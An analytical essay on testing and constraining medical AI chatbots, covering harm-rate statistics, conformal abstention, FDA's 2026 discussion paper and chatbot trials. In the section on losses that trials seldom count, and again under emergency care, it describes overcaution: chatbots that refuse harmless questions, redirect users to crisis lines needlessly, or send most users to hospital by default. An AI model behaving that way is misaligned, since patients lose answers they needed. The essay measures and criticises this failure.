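Suppose testers grade 3,000 conversations of ten turns each and find no harmful reply in the 30,000 turns. With *ρ* = 0.3, the effective sample is 30,000/3.7, or about 8,100 turns. The upper bound on harm per turn rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,700. The new bound is approximate because the formula was designed for estimating averages. The developer also has no harmful replies from which to estimate *ρ*, so has to estimate it from milder, more frequent errors.

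Counting conversations instead of turns is simpler, but conversations can be correlated too. A developer who generates 30,000 test conversations by rewording the messages of 300 invented patients may have evidence about little more than 300 patients.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, as the response library does with its threshold. A developer who reports such a system's error rate has to say whether it is a share of all messages or only of those answered. At a threshold of 0.9, the assistant made 50 errors in 50,000 messages, or 0.1%. But it answered only 25,000 of them, so 0.2% of its answers were wrong. A system can bring its error rate over all messages close to zero by abstaining on almost all of them.

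*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee about correctness among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does the same for a language model that either returns one response or abstains.

To choose a threshold, a developer can test several on labelled messages and keep the lowest one that demonstrably meets the target. The more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. With 20 candidates, a simple correction for this raises the upper bound on the error rate after an error-free test from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of answered messages. More refined methods also need enough data. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a sample that is too small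 cannot certify a system, even if it contains no errors.

Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of answers instead of one. For a 90% guarantee, it could work like this:

1. Take 999 messages for which clinicians have identified the right answer, and compute how badly that answer fits each one, as 1 minus its score.
2. Sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.30.
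3. For each new message, keep every approved answer whose misfit is at most 0.30, which means a score of at least 0.70.

If the new message comes from the same source as the other 999, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 900, which would put it in the set. The argument works however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new messages would not change their probabilities.

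For the patient who woke up at 62, the set would contain both "Take your usual dose tonight", with a score of 0.81, and "Ask your clinic before changing your dose", with 0.78. The software can use the fallback when answers conflict like this. The method suits a finite library. With free text, a right answer can take many equivalent forms, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* notes, so it is hard to define a score that covers them all.

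The 90% guarantee is an average over all messages, so a method that misses every emergency can still meet it. It also does not apply separately to sets that contain just one answer, and those are the answers a developer would want to send. If 600 of 1,000 messages produce a single answer and 80 of the 100 misses are among them, the assistant would be wrong in 13% of the replies it sent.

Recent results suggest that such guarantees are easiest to obtain when the output is rigid. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related method that bounds the expected error. With one standard bound, 47 of the 51 successful certifications came from tasks whose output was JSON, a strict format for structured data. Question answering and classification tasks were almost never certified when the tolerated risk was 10% or less. The method therefore looks more promising for an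 assistant that fills slots in a template than for one that has to choose the right medical answer.

### When the users change

Suppose the developer calibrates the assistant in autumn, when 1% of messages are about fasting. The selector is wrong on 30% of those and on 1% of the rest, so its overall error rate is about 1.3%. During Ramadan, when many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset, the share of fasting questions rises to 15%. The error rate rises to about 5.4%, although the software has not changed. The old messages are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, so the guarantee does not apply.

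*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* applied a calibrated threshold to a different dataset, and the error exceeded the tolerated 10% in 14 of 16 runs. A method that adjusts itself as results come in also failed in 14 runs.

*C-GRPO* (2026) has a milder result. It shows that the loss is at most the distance between the two populations of questions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above the resulting minimum, even on graduate-level science questions. But that minimum can be very low. With a target of 88% and a distance of 0.5, the set is only guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 38% of the time.

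A guarantee can also fail when the users stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) changed only the configuration in which eight small language models ran. When the calibration came from the same configuration, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When it came from a different one, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. For the diabetes assistant, a supplier's change of settings could therefore weaken the guarantee as much as a new group of patients could.

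### FDA's competency approach

In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA considers evaluating generative devices somewhat like physicians, who pass examinations and then work under supervision. FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device frameworks, in words quoted by RAPS.

The assessment would begin with benchmarking, meaning non-clinical tests of the finished device. A foundation model's own scores would probably not be enough because the components around the model also affect how the device performs, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten elements FDA proposes. The tests in the right-hand column are invented examples for the diabetes assistant.

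| Group | Element | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | A patient mentions tiredness, then shaking, then confusion over six messages |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user pleads for advice on a drug that the assistant does not cover |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | A patient asks about a treatment on which guidelines disagree |
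| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | A patient has started a steroid, which can raise blood sugar |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | A patient reports an unexplained low and omits that she skipped dinner |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative and measurement analysis | A patient gives a reading of 5.2 in millimoles per litre, about 94 in US units |
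| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | A patient with limited reading skills has to follow the instructions |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Testers repeat a question in 20 wordings and late in a long conversation |
| Generalisability | Performance across subgroups | Speakers with different accents report the same reading |
| Agentic | Planning and acting safely | The assistant tries to book an appointment and the booking fails |

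According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), not every element would apply to every device, and the amount of evidence would depend on the device's risk. If the assistant uses a response library, reviewers can check most of the communication element while they read the answers, and ordinary code can convert the units. The library does not make it easier to test whether the assistant recognises emergencies.

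Good marks on all the elements would not establish a low harm rate. A system that recognises all 200 emergencies in an examination could still have a miss rate of 1.5%. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health recommended that premarket evaluation also cover error and hallucination rates, the severity of errors, repeatability and stress tests.

Clinical confirmation would follow, because benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users. Innolitics lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

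1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it in a working clinic but keeps its outputs out of patients' care.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study follows new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. But retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment suit a device that reads scans better than one that converses. Suppose a patient talks to a nurse while the assistant runs hidden in shadow deployment. The patient's second message responds to what the nurse said. If the assistant would have asked something else, nobody knows how she would have answered. The developer can grade the assistant's next reply at any point, but not the conversation that would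 have followed. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence.

Studies with actors and prospective studies test whole conversations, but usually few. Google's AMIE experiment had 60 consultations with actors, and even a perfect result in 60 is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge, and the FDA has asked for advice on both.

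The sponsor, the company seeking authorisation, would fix its methods, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The adjudicators who score the results would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA is considering whether outside organisations could supply the adjudicators, maintain the test data or run parts of the assessment.

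### Contaminated tests and model graders

If a public benchmark was in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Suppose the model has seen 40% of the questions and gets all of those right, but only 80% of the others. It will score 88%, and the developer will overestimate how well it handles new patients. The FDA acknowledges this problem, and also that benchmarks can become too easy or fail to represent real patients.

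The best available remedy is for a third party to keep the questions secret, but this protection weakens as the test is reused. Each test run sends the questions to whoever operates the model, which may be the supplier that trains the next version, so the contract has to forbid the operator from keeping them. A developer who repeatedly revises the product after seeing its score also fits it to the test, even without seeing the questions. The third party therefore needs a steady supply of new cases.

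Grading 30,000 conversations would be affordable if another language model did it. In its paper, FDA allows for this and says that its expectations about independence would still apply. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing to device makers, is enthusiastic and suggests that experts annotate 1,000 reports to train a model grader instead of annotating 10,000.

A random sample of 1,000 conversations is too small to validate a grader of rare harms. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, such a sample has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful replies. A grader that approved everything would then agree perfectly with the clinicians. The developer needs to plant several hundred replies that clinicians have judged dangerous and count how many the grader catches. If it catches half, then finding no harmful replies in 30,000 conversations supports an upper limit on the harm rate of only 1 in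 5,000.

Using models from different companies also does little to ensure that their judgments are independent, because they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistake about insulin. Human experts are better at noticing subtle cues and context, according to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), but they also disagree. The medical students who labelled AMIE's replies disagreed on one turn in five. It would be sensible to have a model screen all the conversations and have clinicians read the ones it flags, along with a random sample of the rest.

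### Where the pass mark comes from

Lenz objects that FDA never discussed how to derive acceptance criteria for devices with variable outputs, a problem that better graders do not solve. Lenz thinks FDA should have addressed this before discussing risk and assessment methods. Covington notes that FDA would scale the evidence to the risk but has not said how much testing each level of risk requires.

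The comparators FDA suggests include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The choice of comparator greatly affects how much testing is needed. If the nurses on a clinic's telephone line give dangerous advice in 1 call in 2,000, the assistant can show that it matches them with 6,000 conversations free of dangerous advice, but if their rate is 1 in 20,000, it needs 60,000. Few clinics know their own rate, and measuring it would take an equally large study. Wilson Sonsini reports that FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be no care at all in the middle of the night.

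The Chamber of Commerce would drop general "competency" and test specific tasks under the conditions of intended use. This is the more workable approach, because a developer can turn each task into a requirement with its own kind of evidence. The assistant must never state a dose above the clinician's maximum, and engineers can prove that it meets this requirement. It must miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, which can be shown by testing it on 300 emergencies and finding that it recognises them all. Its overall harm rate must stay below 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 conversations without harm to show. The method does not determine what these limits should be, so for now each developer has to choose them and defend them to a reviewer.

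## What trials show about lost helpfulness

After setting a harm limit, a developer still has to find out how much help users lose when the assistant stays within it. Most of the evidence comes from mental health, where companies sold scripted chatbots for years before language models could hold a conversation. Even there, few trials have compared a constrained system with a generative one. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a paper on mindfulness training, describes direct comparisons between generative AI and existing digital formats as particularly scarce.

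### Two versions of Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot that took people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches them to notice and revise unhelpful thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few direct comparisons between generative and rules-based versions of a chatbot. In October 2023, Woebot's maker, Woebot Health, randomly assigned 160 US adults to one version or the other for two weeks. Both versions asked what was wrong, restated the problem and asked the user whether the restatement was right.

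| | Generative (81 people) | Rules-based (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems Woebot restated correctly, according to the user | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction, out of 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The rules-based version got 31% of problems wrong and the generative version 2%. This is one of the clearest measurements of lost helpfulness in the literature, yet people were equally satisfied with both versions. Perhaps the errors mattered little because users could correct Woebot and carry on, which would also explain the extra exchanges. But the trial was too small to detect modest differences, and it did not measure whether symptoms improved. All its authors worked for Woebot Health.

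The generative version was also tightly constrained. Software screened every message for irrelevant content and signs that the user meant to harm someone, and it checked every reply for banned words before the user saw it. The prompt forbade diagnosis and medical advice. After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. They disliked four replies, of which three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish, and one told a user who felt hungover that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". There were no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the app.

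None of the 2,207 replies broke a rule, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 740 on the rate of rule-breaking. The true bound is looser because the replies came from only 81 people.

### Direct comparisons from 2026

Later trials suggest that generative systems engage people more without necessarily helping them more. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, participants used either Limbic Care, a generative app, or a digital workbook that therapists had written to cover the same curriculum. The app's users opened their materials 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on them. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups, and adverse events did not differ.

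A workbook is the extreme case of approved content, since every word is fixed and it cannot react to the user. It still matched the app on symptoms, which casts doubt on the assumption that engagement brings benefit. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which parts of a generative system help. They asked 543 people to write a personal goal and a plan using one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions, and another gave scripted step-by-step guidance. The other three added a language model that suggested examples, commented on the person's draft, or did both. Scripted guidance improved the goals and plans, and comments on the draft improved them further. Suggestions had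 no effect on the main measures of goal quality. None of these features made people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on them.

If that result carries over to medicine, much of the value of generation lies in responding to what a person has just written, which is what a response library does worst. Users may not rate a system higher for doing this, though. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* compared Aimi, a language model coach that follows a set counselling method, with a rule-based coach. Participants found Aimi's replies relevant and personal but eventually grew frustrated with its habit of reflecting their words back, and user experience scores did not differ significantly between the two coaches.

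Some structure can even make a generative system more helpful. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot built on the same Google model. One had minimal instructions, while the other gathered the patient's context, explained what to expect, gave information, drafted questions for the doctor and summarised, in that order. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults. In surveys afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, against 57.0% of those who used the other. Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the completed structured conversations they reviewed, against 50.6% of the others, and judged both versions similarly safe.

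Both versions still composed their replies freely, so the structure did not make either verifiable. The trial is evidence that some restrictions do not reduce helpfulness, because people preparing for an appointment often do not know what to ask.

A smaller trial found no such advantage. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a generative app with structured therapy sessions, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no treatment for three weeks. Compared with no treatment, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome. Nobody reported an adverse event. Only 39% of the app group completed all nine sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. Part of that gap may come from how sessions were counted,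 since the researchers could track use of the app but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm their own sessions.

### Therabot and the Stanford insulin trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapist did not compare it with a constrained chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a language model that a Dartmouth team had trained further on therapy dialogues written or selected by experts. The 210 participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Mental Elf, 106 of them used Therabot for four weeks, with a daily prompt to do so, while 104 stayed on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly and that users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust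 a human professional.

The comparison group was on a waiting list and received nothing, so the trial cannot separate the effect of free generation from that of daily reminders, attention or the hope of getting better. A scripted chatbot with the same reminders might have produced some of the same improvement. The researchers also reviewed the conversations, so the trial tested free generation under human supervision. Michael Heinz, the lead author, said in The Brighter Side's *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* that no generative agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

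*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence still, because the pilot had no control group. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks among 299 adults who used a model trained for mental health. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

A tightly constrained assistant produced one of the largest benefits in this literature. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the Stanford trial that preceded UpDoc. In the trial, 16 adults with type 2 diabetes used a smart speaker with a rules-based, deterministic assistant, and another 16 received usual care. Each patient's clinician chose the dosing protocol. Every day the patient spent about two minutes reporting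 insulin use and fasting blood sugar, and the assistant replied with the next dose.

| After eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with blood sugar under control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Adherence to insulin | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar (mg/dL) | −45.9 | +23.0 |
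| Episodes of low blood sugar, none severe | 11 | 10 |

The assistant reduced the dose after all 11 of its patients' lows. The benefit came mainly from its ability to adjust the dose every few days, whereas patients on usual care could get a new dose only when they saw a clinician, 1.3 times on average. Adjusting the dose this often takes reliable arithmetic and a patient who answers a few questions, so a more eloquent assistant would have added little.

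The comparison group received little human attention, so we can't tell from this trial how a generative assistant would have done. No severe lows occurred among 16 patients, but with so few patients, the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%.

Constrained chatbots do not reliably improve physical health either. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* describes a trial in which a rule-based chatbot taught people about blood pressure and improved their adherence but did not lower their blood pressure. Insulin treatment may be better suited to such chatbots because a formula can determine the next treatment decision from one daily number.

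A more flexible formula did not significantly improve blood sugar control in another insulin trial, although neither dose calculator tested was conversational. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 33 adults with type 1 diabetes used a calculator that adapted to them and one that did not, for 12 weeks each. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the other's, so distrust may have cancelled out any advantage.

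### Why pooled trials do not settle the question

Meta-analyses combine many trials to get a more precise estimate. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots that used language models. The table gives the improvement over the control groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

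| | Rule-based | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

The language models have the higher estimates, but the intervals are wide enough to include both a very large benefit and serious harm. Neither difference between the types was statistically significant, but this does not show that the types are equally good.

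*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, found a significant difference between types of chatbot. Retrieval-based chatbots, which pick their replies from an existing set, much like a response library, had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Rule-based chatbots had a smaller effect, and the effect of generative chatbots was potentially large but not significant.

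These trials don't establish that response libraries work best, because nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or another, and the trials differ in much besides the chatbot. Suppose a generative chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.5 standard deviations and a scripted one beats a self-help book by 0.2. If the book beats a waiting list by 0.3, the two chatbots are equally effective.

The trials also differ in their participants. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that depression improved by 0.58 standard deviations in trials with young people and by 0.17 in trials with middle-aged people. This gap is about three times the gap between the two designs in the depression row above. One design could therefore look better just because its trials recruited more students.

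A single odd result can also dominate when there are so few trials. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and rated the certainty of the evidence on symptoms as very low. Their analysis included an implausible effect of 3.3 standard deviations from the original Woebot trial of 2017, even though its users had complained of frequent misunderstandings. The review also found no significant difference in completion rates between chatbot types, but it left language models out of that comparison because everyone had finished in one of the language-model trials and the statistical analysis failed.

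### Losses that trials seldom count

An average symptom score can miss many unhelpful replies. A scripted system may respond to a message its author did not foresee as if the user had said something else. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes this in a simulator where trainee helpline counsellors talk to a virtual child. When a counsellor said something not on the list of recognised inputs, the rule-based child brought up what it currently wanted, while the version with a language model could handle the new input. Woebot's 31% is the best available figure for how often this kind of failure happens, and it comes from a product that had been in use for years.

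Unanswered questions are harder to count because a menu prevents people from asking them. Users of QuitBot, a chatbot for quitting smoking, disliked being unable to ask free-form questions, according to *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* reports the same complaint from tests of scripted chatbots in genetics.

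In *A Chatbot to Meet Parents’ Information Needs for Sickle Cell Trait*, by contrast, parents who used a scripted chatbot about newborn screening liked its menu, and some would not have known what to ask without it. In an earlier genetics project, few patients asked open-ended questions even when they could. How much helpfulness is lost by using a script therefore depends on the subject, because a single test result raises a limited set of questions, unlike living with diabetes.

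Some users abandon both template-based and generative chatbots. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) links older exercise-coaching chatbots, which relied on templates, with frustration and attrition, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) warns that repetitive phrasing tires people. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, people abandoned 42.5% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 41.1% with the minimally prompted one. The average dropout rate in the studies that Du and colleagues pooled was 15%, though in one study it was 72%. Rates outside trials are probably higher, since trial participants often get reminders and sometimes payment.

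The loss that guardrails are most likely to cause is excessive refusal, in which a system declines a harmless request or unnecessarily diverts the user to a crisis line. The Woebot trial shows how easily a study can miss it. The trial's guardrails scored 100% on a test that a chatbot could also pass by refusing everything. In the generative group, 20 of 81 people wrote at least one message that the software flagged as a possible sign of intent to harm, as did 13 of 78 in the rules-based group. The trial had excluded people who were planning suicide or had attempted it in the past year, so some of these alarms may well have been false. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many were, or how many reasonable questions the off-topic filter turned away.

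Measuring excessive refusal requires a separate set of messages that sound dangerous but are not. For example, a patient may ask the diabetes assistant what an insulin overdose feels like because she is afraid of having one. If clinicians collect 1,000 such messages and the assistant refuses 80, its excessive refusal rate is 8%. At that rate, if 2,500 of its 50,000 monthly conversations contain such a question, it turns away 200 people a month who needed an answer.

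Removing the guardrails would bring back the errors they prevent. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a study in which widely used language models replied inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts. A developer should therefore report the rates of both inappropriate and unhelpful replies for the same version.

### Why Woebot closed

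The Woebot app launched in 2017, and in 2021 the FDA gave Woebot Health's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review. Despite Woebot's record of trials, the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). This was already a problem when the chatbot was scripted, and adding generative AI made it worse because FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models. Darcy also said that AI was moving faster than FDA could regulate it. The company kept a team of nine to build a new product that FDA would not regulate.

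A product whose every sentence is open to inspection can thus lose to products that nobody has checked. Woebot Health had to pay for evidence because it wanted to treat a disease. A general chatbot that makes no medical claim avoids that expense, though people can still talk to it about their depression. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* attributes Woebot's closure partly to a broader preference for more adaptive, generative systems. But Darcy's own account is mostly about regulation and does not establish that users left because the scripts were dull.

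Woebot closed because proving safety cost too much. Yara AI, a less constrained generative therapy app, also shut down, in November 2025, because its co-founder Joe Braidwood no longer believed it was safe. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that he had concluded such systems become dangerous when someone in crisis turns to them, even if they have been trained on mental health content.

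### Rare harms and newer models

No trial described here could have detected a rare harm. The largest, Tan's, covered 802 people, and if none of them had suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 270. A trial comparing two designs would need about 235,000 independent conversations in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000.

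Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Woebot's trial excluded anyone with a suicide plan, Limbic's excluded people who said they might harm themselves, and Kuta's excluded those in psychiatric treatment. These precautions are sensible, but a released product has no such filter, so the absence of serious adverse events in these trials is weak evidence of safety for the high-risk users who were Braidwood's reason for closing Yara.

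The trials also used models well behind those that people use in late 2026. Woebot's generative version ran mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, though the results appeared in 2025. Kuta's ChatGPT group used GPT-4o, and even Tan's trial, which ended in May 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models follow long conversations and unusual requests much better, so the trials probably understate how much helpfulness developers now give up by using a response library. Whether the harm rate has risen or fallen is harder to guess, since a more capable model makes fewer crude mistakes but may be more convincing when it is wrong.

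The insulin trial is more relevant today because its result applies to any product that uses the same dosing rule and records patients' readings at least as accurately.

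## Deciding which functions to constrain

The Stanford insulin assistant could do little besides record readings and apply a dosing rule, and its patients needed little else from it. Such a design couldn't help a patient who wants to know why her blood sugar rises overnight. Many products have to handle both kinds of request, so a developer should choose a design for each function rather than one for the whole product. That means listing the functions, working out how much damage a wrong answer could do in each, and then asking whether a constraint would prevent enough of that damage to justify the help it takes away.

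### Placing each function on FDA's grid

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA outlined a grid for judging the harm a function could cause. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring list four positions along it: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A risk score for future heart disease is an example of the first, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is an example of the second. The vertical axis shows how badly relying on a wrong output could hurt someone, from limited to severe.

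A function can be high on one axis and low on the other. Innolitics reports that even when software only provides information, the risk can be low, as with advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy, or high, as with advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

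Wilson Sonsini notes that the risk of an output may also depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, or a generalist or a specialist. FDA is also considering a higher risk ranking for functions that measure something, because users often can't tell when a number is wrong.

The diabetes assistant's functions might rank as follows. FDA's examples support ranking dosing advice and emergency advice high, but the other rankings are judgments that a reviewer could dispute.

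| Function | Activity | Harm from a wrong answer | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how insulin works | Non-directive information | Limited | Free generation with a check |
| Telling the patient whether a reading is low | Non-directive information | Severe, since she may not notice the error | Ordinary code |
| Giving tonight's dose | Action-directing information | Severe | Deterministic core |
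| Deciding whether symptoms need emergency care | Action-directing information | Severe | Separate check on every message, with approved wording |
| Booking a routine clinic visit | Autonomous action | Limited | Free conversation, with the patient confirming the booking |

In its comments to FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that such placements are open to dispute. It argues that without objective criteria and worked examples, two manufacturers may describe similar devices differently, and reviewers will have no common standard for correcting them. The Chamber also fears that a small change in description will bring a much heavier regulatory burden, so manufacturers will design around the boundary instead of the risk. Finally, it objects to treating every patient-facing function as riskier, because a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much less dangerous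 than one that tells the patient to change her medication now. This last point seems right, and it is a good reason to classify functions rather than whole products.

Some functions may pose so little risk that FDA does not currently enforce device requirements for them. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives the example of software that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day", a coping technique for moments of increased anxiety. But a model that writes a new technique each day could end up giving treatment advice, so a developer who adds free generation to such a function should reassess its place on the grid.

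### When a conversation turns into an instruction

A function's place on the grid can also shift during a conversation. Suppose a patient asks what counts as low blood sugar, and the assistant answers that anything below 70 does. She says she woke up at 62, and the assistant explains that taking slightly too high a dose the night before is a common cause. When she asks what people do about that, it replies that someone on 20 units would often take 16 to 18 the next evening, which gives her a dose even though the assistant never said what she should do.

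FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive as it gets more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA is therefore considering whether to evaluate conversational devices on whole, realistic conversations.

When a developer constrains only some of a product's functions, the danger is that conversations belonging in a constrained function will reach the free-generating part. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations about dosing each month, and the software that routes messages fails to recognise 1% of them. The free-generating part will then handle 100 dosing conversations a month. Routing each message separately helps, since the first message often doesn't show where the conversation will go. Checking replies before sending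 them also helps. Ordinary code can hold back any reply in which a number appears next to "units", but it will miss "a little less than usual", so a second model has to look for phrases like that. Testers should start conversations in the harmless function and try to steer them into the dangerous one.

### Sending too many people to emergency care

An assistant that decides who needs emergency care has to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. The Chamber agrees with the FDA that a risk assessment should consider the harm from both.

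Let *q* be the probability that a patient's symptoms are an emergency. Sending her to hospital makes sense when

*q* × (cost of a missed emergency) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of a needless visit)

If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless visit, the assistant should send a user for care whenever *q*, the probability of an emergency, is above about 1%. This policy is right even if most of the people it sends at that threshold are fine.

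The calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. If they lead one patient in five to ignore the advice, an assistant that recognises every emergency will in practice fail in 20% of them. One that recognises only 95% but keeps its users' trust would fail in about 5%.

Constraints can make this problem worse, because "go to the emergency department" is a tempting fallback. If a library has no answer for a quarter of the assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations, this fallback would tell 12,500 people a month to go to hospital, most of them with ordinary questions, even though the developer would record very few harmful answers.

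### The break-even rule

FDA's grid helps a developer rank functions by risk, but it does not determine which ones to constrain. FDA has not tied the grid's regions to amounts of testing or, as Covington points out, to the three existing classes of medical device. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch a wrong output, so harm becomes more likely. But neither axis measures how often the output is wrong or how much good the function does when it is right.

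A rule for choosing needs both. Let *L* be the average loss when a user receives a harmful answer, and *B* the average benefit per conversation that users give up under the constraint. The constraint is worthwhile when

(fall in harm rate) × *L* > *B*

or, after rearranging,

*L*/*B* > 1 / (fall in harm rate)

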